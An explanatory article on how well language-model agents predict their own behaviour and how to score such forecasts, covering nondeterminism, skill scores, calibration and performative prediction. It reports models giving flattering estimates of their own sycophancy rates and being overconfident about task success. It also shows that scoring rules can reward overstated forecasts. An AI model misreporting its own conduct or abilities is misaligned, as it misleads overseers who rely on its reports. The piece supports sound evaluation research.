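# Can a language-model agent predict its own future behaviour, and how should its accuracy be measured?

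## What counts as a language model predicting itself

In research on language models, self-prediction is a model's statement, made before the event, of what it would output, choose, do or achieve in a specified situation. A language model is a program that continues text, and the chatbots and coding assistants built on such models will readily answer a question like "would you change your answer if the user objected?" Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by setting up the situation and watching what happens. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) cites psychological work that found systematic bias in people's forecasts of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Measuring a language model's accuracy requires a careful definition of "the model's behaviour", because a model given the same prompt twice may do two different things.

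### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula in its usual form, where $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called the temperature:

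$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more frequent. As the temperature approaches 0, the software picks the most probable token almost every time.

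In an example from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If each animal is a single token and these figures hold at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "cat" to about 78% and lowers "bat" to about 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers "cat" to about 47% and raises "bat" to about 19%.

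A model's behaviour is a distribution over possible outputs. If a model at temperature 1 answers "cat" 60% of the time and "bat" 10% of the time, the correct forecast for "cat" is 60%, not a yes or no. The correct forecast that the second letter will be "a" is 70%, since both words share it. A self-prediction is therefore judged against the model's realised behaviour, meaning what it does when someone runs it in the situation, usually several times.

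A model's output can still vary at temperature 0, a setting evaluators often use because it should remove the randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

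The texts differed because of rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. These small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the team rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In the original runs, the accuracy of a forecast would also have depended on how much of the text it had to predict. A forecast of "Queens" would have been right 99% of the time, but no forecast of the full text could have been right more than 7.8% of the time.

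*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this kind of variation token by token and found that it hardly matters when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but matters a good deal when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Evaluators cannot always reduce this variation. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

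Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text where the model reasons before answering. This often improves the answer, but it adds a long stretch of sampled text, and two runs on the same question can diverge at any token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens lead to different chains of thought and can change the accuracy of the final answers.

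Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already gone through its main training and training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. This adjusts the model's internal parameters and hence its behaviour. Researchers use fine-tuning to teach models to predict themselves (Binder and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 examples), but it may also change the behaviour the model is learning to predict.

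### From model to agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness constructs the prompts, reads the model's output, carries out any tool calls (such as running a command or opening a web page), stores any information that needs to be kept, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing continues without a person steering it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process and the use of tools, and "workflow" for systems in which code written in advance determines the steps.

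A coding agent given a bug report might search the files, edit two of them, run the tests, see a failure and try again. The full sequence of steps and observations in one attempt is a trajectory. Predicting a trajectory differs from predicting a word because chance differences accumulate over many steps, and part of what happens comes from outside the model, such as a failing test or a changed web page. It is also less obvious which agent the prediction is about, since the same model in a different harness, or with different tools or instructions, is a different agent and may behave differently. A self-prediction about an agent therefore has to specify the set-up as well as the task.

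### The test in two conversations

Binder and colleagues' version of the basic experiment needs two separate conversations. In one, the researcher asks the model for the next number in the sequence "1, 4, 6", and the model answers, for instance, 2. In the other, the researcher quotes the same prompt and asks whether the model's response to it would be even or odd. If the model replies "even", its prediction matches its behaviour.

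The conversations are separate because a model that has just predicted "even" could make the prediction come true by picking an even number. The sequence has no single obvious continuation, so the answer depends on the particular model and cannot be worked out by arithmetic. Binder and colleagues chose their material to draw varied responses from different models. They ask about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the framing, continue the quoted prompt as usual, and be right without predicting anything.

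They also forbid chain of thought in the prediction, because they hypothesize that a basic capacity for self-knowledge would not depend on it. This prevents the model from writing out its continuation of the sequence and then checking whether the number is even. Such a rehearsal would be acceptable if the only goal were an accurate forecast, but not if a researcher wants to know what the model can do without one.

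One correct prediction is weak evidence that a model can predict itself. If a model gives even numbers 80% of the time, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time, so researchers test many sequences and compare the model's score with that of the fixed guess. When behaviour varies from run to run, they also sample it repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues judge predictions against the most common answer over several runs. When Binder and colleagues wanted the whole distribution of answers, they ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1.

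### What researchers ask models to predict

The even-or-odd question is about a feature of a short answer. This is the easiest kind of target because the model writes very little text before the predicted feature appears. Other examples are the second character of a reply and, in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), its first, second or third word. Features of a long answer are much harder to predict. When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the models did no better than always giving the same guess.

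A model can also predict a choice, such as whether it would pick the option that makes more money or the one that pays off sooner. The answer may still be a single letter, but it reflects something like a preference. *Me, Myself, and π* presents an ethical dilemma and asks the model to forecast the probability that it will settle on each of the two options after reasoning step by step. The model therefore has to predict the outcome of reasoning it has not yet done.

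A model can also predict how an edit to its prompt would affect its answer, which requires it to compare two situations. Zeng and colleagues took a school-level arithmetic problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered correctly with 623, and inserted a short misleading statement. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini did so in all 10. When the researchers asked each model whether the edit would change its final answer, both replied "No".

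Predicting success on a long task goes further, because success depends on the whole trajectory. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to be estimated as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. Before a coding task, that information is the problem description and read-only access to the code. The estimating agent and the working agent share a model but may have different instructions, so "self" here means the underlying model.

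The last kind is conduct in a situation with something at stake, such as giving in to a user who wrongly objects, misusing a tool, or lying under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, treat such conduct as a set of rates. For example, they measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each academic subject, then ask the model to estimate those rates. Each rate summarizes many conversations, none of which are in the model's context when it makes the estimate. Some estimates also make the model look better than others, and Blandfort and Pawar found that the models' estimates tended to be flattering.

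This order of difficulty is only approximate. An agent that always fails a certain type of task is easy to forecast, however long the task is, and nobody can predict a one-word answer better than chance when two answers are equally likely.

### Three neighbouring questions

Asking a model why it gave an answer is not asking for a self-prediction, because the answer already exists. The model's explanation can sound convincing even if there is no direct way to check it. Some explanations do imply predictions, however. If a model attributes its answer to the third sentence of the prompt, a researcher can ask it whether it would answer differently without that sentence, then delete it and check. Zeng and colleagues include a task of this type, in which the model must say which part of the prompt would most affect its output if removed.

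Confidence in an answer already given is the measure most easily confused with self-prediction, because both are expressed as a probability of being right. They differ in when the model gives the number and what it has seen by then. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a model makes a decision and then, with that decision in view, chooses whether to act on it or pass it to a human. Kaddour and colleagues ask for estimates before, during and after the work, and only those from before the start are self-predictions in the full sense. The figure in their abstract, an agent that succeeds 22% of the time but predicts a 77% success rate, comes from the last stage, when the model was reviewing a finished piece of code, so it is evidence about judging work. The older question of whether a model can tell if it will answer a factual question correctly does count as self-prediction,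 provided that the model makes its prediction before answering.

A report on an internal state describes what is happening inside the network, such as which concept its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) represent at that moment. Checking such a report requires examining or intervening on those activations, whereas checking a self-prediction only requires running the model. Zeng and colleagues define their subject in this behavioural sense and leave open how a model arrives at a correct reply. It may draw on its own internals, on cues in the prompt, or on general knowledge of how language models behave. Researchers dispute whether accurate self-prediction can ever be evidence of introspection, meaning self-report that depends on the model's own internal states.

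### When to ask and when to run the model

In practice, the source of a correct forecast often does not matter. Someone delegating a task wants to know the chance of success before paying for the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues add two later uses: stopping an attempt that is likely to fail and sending doubtful results to a human reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the cost of errors in the estimate. If human review costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, an agent with accurate probabilities minimises expected cost by acting only when its chance of being right is at least $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If a wrong action costs four times as much as review, the threshold is 75%. An agent that overrates itself by ten points will act when its true chance is 65%, where the expected cost of error is 1.4 times the cost of review. The agent in their model already has an answer when it decides whether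 to act, but the same arithmetic applies to a forecast made before the work starts.

Running the model is often better than asking it to predict its behaviour, because a run shows the behaviour directly. Binder and colleagues concede this about their own tasks, where one can find out whether the model's next number would be even by giving it the sequence and checking the output. When a run takes seconds and can do no harm, twenty runs give a fair estimate of the distribution without relying on the model's account. Asking becomes useful when runs are expensive or dangerous, as when testing how often an agent exceeds its instructions on a live payment system. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions involving tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully.

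## How a self-prediction is scored

When a self-prediction is a yes or a no, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's reply matches what it did. Write $r_i$ for the reply in case $i$, $g_i$ for the realised behaviour and $N$ for the number of cases. The bracket below equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i = g_i]$$

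A model that forecasts 100 cases and gets 70 right has an accuracy of 0.70. High accuracy may only reflect regular behaviour, as with the model that mostly gives even numbers. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer flips under only 5% of edits to its prompts. That model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no flip". A model whose answers flip half the time would score 0.50 with the same prediction.

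Researchers must also decide how to score refusals. Binder and colleagues found that models without special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong prediction so that a model could not gain by declining the hard cases. Zeng and colleagues likewise give the worst possible score to any reply their software cannot read. Both choices are sensible, but a poor score can then reflect unwillingness to answer or bad formatting as well as bad forecasting.

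### Skill and the base-rate predictor

The remedy for the "no flip" problem is to compare the model with a base-rate predictor, a rule that knows only how often the model behaves each way overall and ignores the particular case. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it always gives the most common answer. For questions about a rate, it always gives the average rate. Zeng and colleagues compute it from the same test cases that the model faces, which makes it the best constant guess in hindsight. They define skill as the model's score $s$ minus the base-rate predictor's score $b$:

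$$\text{skill} = s - b$$

Suppose the model that flips 5% of the time gets 97 of 100 cases right. Its skill is 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. A model that flips half the time and gets 70 right has a skill of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Since no score exceeds 1, skill cannot exceed $1-b$, which is 0.05 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. Much of the gap in skill comes from this difference in the maximum.

A relative version divides by the room left above the base rate:

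$$\text{relative skill} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Both models now score 0.40, meaning each removes 40% of the errors the constant guess would make. Weather forecasters have long used this form, but it is unstable when $b$ is close to 1. With five flips in 100 cases, one more correct reply adds 0.01 to skill but 0.20 to relative skill, and with no flips the formula divides by zero. Publishing $s$ and $b$ is safest, because readers can calculate either version from them.

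A model can have zero or negative skill even if it has information about which cases are more likely to flip. The base-rate predictor is given the overall flip rate, but the model is not, and misjudging that rate lowers the model's score.

### Scoring a stated rate

Many self-predictions are numbers. In one of their worked cases, Zeng and colleagues showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a Python exercise about nested parentheses and asked for the probability that its code would call any function from a list of built-in ones. The model replied 0.92, on the grounds that it would very likely use Python's `max` function. The researchers then sampled five solutions. One of them called `max`, and the other four kept track of the maximum by hand, so the observed rate was 0.20. For rates, the score is one minus the squared error:

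$$1-(r-g)^2 = 1-(0.92-0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$$

With an observed rate of 0.20, a score of 0.48 is close to the bottom of the scale. The worst possible prediction, a rate of 1, would have scored 0.36, and a noncommittal 0.5 would have scored 0.91. Squared-error scores cluster near the top of the scale, which is another reason to subtract the base-rate predictor's score.

Five runs is a small sample, so it is fair to ask whether the model was merely unlucky. It was not. If its code really called one of those functions 92% of the time, five runs would show the feature once or never in only about 1 test out of 5,000. The true rate is still poorly known, though. One occurrence in five is compatible with anything from about 1% to 72% at the usual 95% confidence level. (Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it gives no idea of how often such failures happen.)

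### The noise ceiling

The observed rate is only an estimate of the model's behaviour, and this limits how well any forecast can score. Let $p$ be the true rate and $\hat g$ the rate observed in $n$ independent runs. The expected squared error of a forecast $r$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\hat g)^2\big] = (r-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The $(r-p)^2$ part is the forecast's own error. The rest is sampling noise, which stays even when the forecast is exactly right. For a behaviour with a true rate of 60%, the noise is 0.24 with one run, 0.048 with five and 0.012 with twenty, so a perfect forecast can expect to score 0.76, 0.952 or 0.988. Averaging over all the cases in a test gives the noise ceiling, the best expected score that any predictor could reach:

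$$\text{ceiling} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}$$

The true rates are unknown, but with at least two runs per case, each noise term can be estimated as $\hat g(1-\hat g)/(n-1)$. If the behaviour occurs in one of five runs, the estimate is 0.16/4 = 0.04. A single run per case has no spread from which to estimate the noise, so the ceiling is unknown unless another source provides it.

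With squared error, the noise adds the same amount to the model's error as to the base-rate predictor's, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The highest expected skill therefore equals the variance of the true rates across cases. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that variance is 1/12, or about 0.08. Its maximum is 0.25, which occurs when half the cases have a rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 1.

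The highest possible skill depends on the kind of question, which matters when researchers average skill over several kinds. Zeng and colleagues give the range of skill as −1 to 1, and their benchmark averages nine tasks. On a yes-or-no task, skill can be at most 0.50, because always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time. The maximum is 0.67 on a task with three options and 0.25 on a rate task. Only the two free-text tasks allow a skill of 1, because the base-rate predictor scores zero on them by definition, so a model's whole score there counts as skill. A flawless forecaster could therefore average no more than about 0.54 over the nine tasks, and an average of 0.2 would be a much better result than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.

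### When the answer key is a majority vote

A yes-or-no label based on the most common outcome of several runs can be wrong. If a behaviour occurs 60% of the time, the correct reply to "will you usually do this?" is yes. But in five runs the behaviour will be in the minority about 32% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.317$$

In cases like this one, a perfect forecaster would appear to be right only 68% of the time. Even with 21 runs, the label has a 17% chance of being wrong.

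Questions about edited prompts are worse off, because the label compares two majorities. Take a model that chooses between two answers, 60 to 40, and an edit that has no effect on it at all. Five runs with the edit and five without will produce different majorities about 43% of the time, and the answer key will record a flip that the edit did not cause. Zeng and colleagues also use a finer measure, the flip rate, which compares each of $K$ answers $a$ to the original prompt with each of $K$ answers $a'$ to the edited one:

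$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a'_j]$$

If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, an edit that has no effect on it will still have an expected flip rate of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A model that correctly predicted "this edit would make no difference to me" would therefore lose marks. Running the original prompt repeatedly and comparing the answers would show how much of a flip rate is ordinary variation.

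Zeng and colleagues compared 18 models using one run per prompt to keep costs down. They asked for temperature 0, at which one run is often enough, but the Anthropic and OpenAI interfaces force the temperature to 1 when a model reasons before answering. For those models, each label comes from a single random draw. Using one run also produces many ties. When a question asks which of three edits is most likely to change the answer, and none changes it in its one run, the scoring counts any reply as correct, for both the model and the base-rate predictor. In a check on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the number of runs per prompt made little difference to average skill, but that result may not hold for reasoning models at temperature 1.

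Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 unless one wants to study the model at that temperature, because doing so changes its behaviour. A forecast of 60% for "cat" that was exactly right at temperature 1 would be badly wrong at temperature 0. Where the answer is a single token and the interface reveals the model's next-token probabilities, he recommends reading them, which gives $p$ directly and removes the noise. This does not work for answers that follow a chain of thought, which require repeated runs.

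### Probabilities of success

Before a long task, the useful forecast is usually a probability of success, and the outcome is a plain success or failure. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it believes. For example, a model might forecast success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 on five tasks, then succeed at the 0.9 task and one of the 0.6 tasks. Its squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.25. A base-rate predictor, which always forecasts the actual success rate of 0.4, would score 0.24, slightly better than the model.

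The Brier score combines two things that are worth separating. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the tasks to which a model gives 70%, it should complete about 70%. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average forecast $\bar f_m$ and the success rate $\bar o_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

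$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\bar f_m-\bar o_m\big|$$

If the five forecasts are split into one bin below 0.5 and another above it, the bins have gaps of 0.30 (one task) and 0.225 (four tasks), which gives an ECE of 0.24. A cruder measure, which doesn't use bins, is the average forecast minus the overall success rate, here 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls this overconfidence.

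ECE should be interpreted alongside the number of tasks. When a bin holds few tasks, the observed frequency can differ from the average forecast by chance, and a difference in either direction raises ECE. With 100 tasks spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.10.

Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks a model will complete from those it will fail. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

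$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,o_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,o_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f_i>f_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[f_i=f_j]\Big)$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of successes and $N_0$ the number of failures. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five tasks allow six pairs of a success and a failure. The higher forecast belongs to the success in four pairs, one pair is tied and one is the wrong way round, so AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Only the order of the forecasts matters. Lowering all five by 0.24, which removes the overconfidence, leaves AUROC as it was and improves everything else:

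| | As stated | All lowered by 0.24 | Constant 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE (two bins) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The constant forecast gives every task a 40% chance of success. Since 40% of the tasks do succeed, it is perfectly calibrated and has the best ECE in the table. But because every task gets the same number, the forecast has no discrimination and is useless for deciding which task to attempt. A low ECE alone is therefore no evidence that a model can distinguish the tasks it is likely to complete from those it is likely to fail.

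A constant forecast can also be wrong about the level. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues built on GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at 35% of their tasks, while the same model, reviewing the finished code, gave an average estimate of 73%. As an illustration, suppose one forecaster says 35% for every task and another says 73%. Their Brier scores are

$$0.35\times0.65^2+0.65\times0.35^2\approx0.23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.35\times0.27^2+0.65\times0.73^2\approx0.37$$

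Both have an AUROC of 0.5, so the whole difference comes from calibration. The model's real estimates varied from task to task, and their Brier score was 0.40, worse than the constant 73%. To see how that can happen, write the Brier score in terms of averages (with bars), variances and covariance:

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar f-\bar o)^2+\mathrm{Var}(o)+\mathrm{Var}(f)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,o)$$

Varying the forecasts adds their variance to the score, where lower is better. The variation improves the score overall only if the forecasts' covariance with the outcomes exceeds half that variance.

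Poor calibration is much easier to correct than poor discrimination. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps a model's stated probabilities onto observed success rates. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates above, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order. Platt scaling needs a record of past outcomes, and the lower ECE describes the corrected forecasts rather than those the model made unaided.

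Noise also limits the scores a forecaster can reach on these measures. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster states each one exactly. It would have a Brier score of about 0.17 and an AUROC of about 0.83 if each task were attempted once. An AUROC of 0.75 on such tasks would be about three-quarters of the way from chance (0.5) to the best attainable value.

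### Whole distributions

For the model that answers "cat", "bear" or "bat" (60%, 30% and 10%), a correct forecast of the second letter is a distribution: 0.7 for "a" and 0.3 for "e". To check forecasts of this kind, Binder and colleagues use mean absolute deviation, or MAD. They sample both the behaviour and the prediction repeatedly, so the model's forecast is the share of its replies that name each letter. They sort the behaviours into bins by how often they occurred, compare the average actual frequency $\bar p_m$ with the average predicted frequency $\bar q_m$ in each of $M$ bins, and average the gaps:

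$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big|\bar p_m-\bar q_m\big|$$

If the model predicts "a" 60% of the time and "e" 40%, each letter is off by ten points and MAD is 0.10. MAD is useful for checking whether common behaviours get high probabilities and rare ones low probabilities. It is less useful for single cases, because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, if two prompts in the same bin each have a true frequency of 0.7 and the predictions are 0.5 and 0.9, they contribute no deviation. Sorting by observed frequency also makes even perfect predictions look slightly too low in the top bin, because some behaviours there came up unusually often by luck.

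Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a predicted distribution $q$ is from the actual distribution $p$ in a single case:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x}p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the forecast matches the actual distribution, and it grows quickly when the forecast gives too little probability to something that happens. For the three animals, a forecast of 50% cat, 30% bear and 20% bat has a divergence of 0.04. A forecast of 70%, 29% and 1% has a slightly smaller total squared error, but its divergence is 0.15 because it gives "bat" 1% when it occurs 10% of the time. A forecast of 0% for "bat" would make the divergence infinite. KL divergence is a reasonable choice when researchers are worried about a rare but harmful action that the model predicts it would almost never take. Unless the researcher first adds a small amount to every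 count, it is a poor choice when the probabilities come from only twenty samples, because a possible reply may easily be missing from them.

### Error bars

Any of these scores comes from a limited set of tasks and a limited number of runs, and both limits create uncertainty. Miller separates them. Let $x$ be a task's expected score, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its score from run to run, $n$ the number of tasks and $K$ the number of runs per task. The variance of the average score $\bar s$ is

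$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

In his example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. Ten runs each reduce it to 3.2, but more runs can't reduce it below 2.9, because the 100 tasks are still only a sample of those that could have been in the test.

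Miller recommends averaging the runs within each task and computing the standard error from the spread of those task averages, which accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent observations is a common mistake, and gives a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Leaving out the variation between runs is also a mistake, because it treats one lucky or unlucky attempt as the model's typical behaviour. The model's forecast may also change when the question is asked again, and repeating the question for each task includes that variation in the same way. However, error bars do not correct the noise penalty $p(1-p)/n$, which lowers every squared-error score on average, so adding tasks makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

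Tasks can also come in groups, such as several edits to the same problem or several bugs from the same codebase. A model that misjudges one task is likely to misjudge others in the same group, so the test provides less independent evidence than it would with the same number of unrelated tasks. Clustered standard errors account for this. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

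Skill is the difference between two scores on the same cases, so its standard error should be calculated from the case-by-case differences. In the earlier example, the model gave 97 correct replies in 100 cases, five of which were flips. Suppose it caught three of the flips and raised one false alarm. Compared with always saying "no flip", it gains three cases, loses one and ties on 96. Its skill is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. On the relative scale, its skill is 0.40, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. These intervals are approximate because the base rate is itself an estimate. Repeatedly resampling whole tasks at random from the test set, and recomputing the base rate and the skill each time, also accounts for the uncertainty in the base rate.

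AUROC needs its own confidence interval, which Barkan and colleagues calculate using DeLong's standard method. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for forecasts made before the work began, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with anything from no discrimination to a fair amount. Rankings of models are even less reliable because they involve many comparisons at once. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

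## What theory says can and cannot be predicted

Some forecasts would fail even with unlimited runs and perfect scoring. Theorists have given four reasons, each of which rules out less than it first seems to: the actor may react to the forecast, the computation may be too long to anticipate, small uncertainties may build up over many steps, and an agent that is still deciding may be unable to predict its decision.

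### When the actor learns of the forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics could not make economic forecasting work, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the formal reply to two 1954 papers. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the apparent winner or to the underdog. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) wrote about prices and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can.

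Suppose someone tells an agent that it will do something with probability $q$, and that hearing this makes the agent do it with probability $b(q)$. The forecast is accurate only if $q = b(q)$. For example, an agent might be more likely to ask for approval before deleting files if it hears that it probably will:

$$b(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

If the forecaster tells the agent there is a 30% chance it will ask, the agent asks 45% of the time. If the forecaster says 60%, the agent asks 60% of the time, so the forecast is still correct after the agent hears it.

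Simon's argument shows that such a point exists whenever $b$ is continuous. On a graph of $b(q)$ against $q$, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at $q=0$ and ends on or below it at $q=1$. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is accurate at that point.

A contrarian agent, which always does the opposite of its forecast, has no such point. Suppose it acts if the announced figure is below 50% and refrains otherwise. Then $b$ jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never equals $q$. The problem has nothing to do with free will, since a one-line program could follow this rule, and more knowledge or computing power would not help the forecaster. If the agent instead became undecided as the figure approached 50%, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. But continuity is an idealisation for a language model, which reads the figure as text and may react quite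 differently to "49%" and "50%".

An onlooker who stays silent can still predict the contrarian by working out what the forecaster will announce and expecting the opposite.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, applied similar reasoning to a person choosing between porridge and prunes. Even an observer who knew the complete state of her brain could not offer her an infallible forecast, because reading it would change her brain. A new forecast that allowed for this change would change her brain again, and so on without end. MacKay accepted that an observer who kept the forecast from her could predict her choice if the brain is deterministic. He published the argument in *Mind* in 1960 as "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) explains that "logical indeterminacy" means the observer's description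 may be valid for the observer, but the person it describes would be wrong to believe it.

An endless series of corrections can still converge on an accurate forecast. In the approval example, the corrected figures are 30%, 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, halving the distance to 60% each time, and a forecaster who knows $b$ can solve for 60% directly. MacKay accepted that a scientist could similarly find a description of a person's breathing that would still be right after the person had read it. He denied that this could work for the part of the brain that takes in the description. His objection is stronger against a complete description of a brain than against a single probability.

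MacKay also pointed out that if a prediction of 60% is accurate only because the agent has accepted it, the agent was not obliged to accept it. The 1954 results do not contradict this. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) contrasts this case with predicting an eclipse, where anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data must also accept the date they predict.

The 1954 proofs also do not show whether anyone can find the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a market model with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

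### Several accurate forecasts, and scores that reward inaccurate ones

A response function can also have several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

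Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A forecaster who started slightly above 60% and kept correcting would drift to 90%, and one who started slightly below would drift to 10%. Accuracy alone does not determine which forecast the newspaper should publish, and the choice has a large effect on whether the bank survives.

Influence over the outcome also upsets the scoring rules. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if they cannot change the outcome. In the approval example the expected score is

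$$b(q)(1-q)^2 + \big(1-b(q)\big)q^2 = 0.3 - 0.1q$$

The expected score is lowest, and so best, when the forecaster announces 100%. The agent then asks for approval 80% of the time and the expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60%. Training a model to improve this score would reward it for overstating the probability by 20 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, that is, every rule under which honest forecasting is the only best strategy when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, an accurate forecast that is less than certain almost never gets the best score. For yes-or-no forecasts with limited influence, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to the accurate one as desired, but they show that this is impossible in general with more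 than two outcomes.

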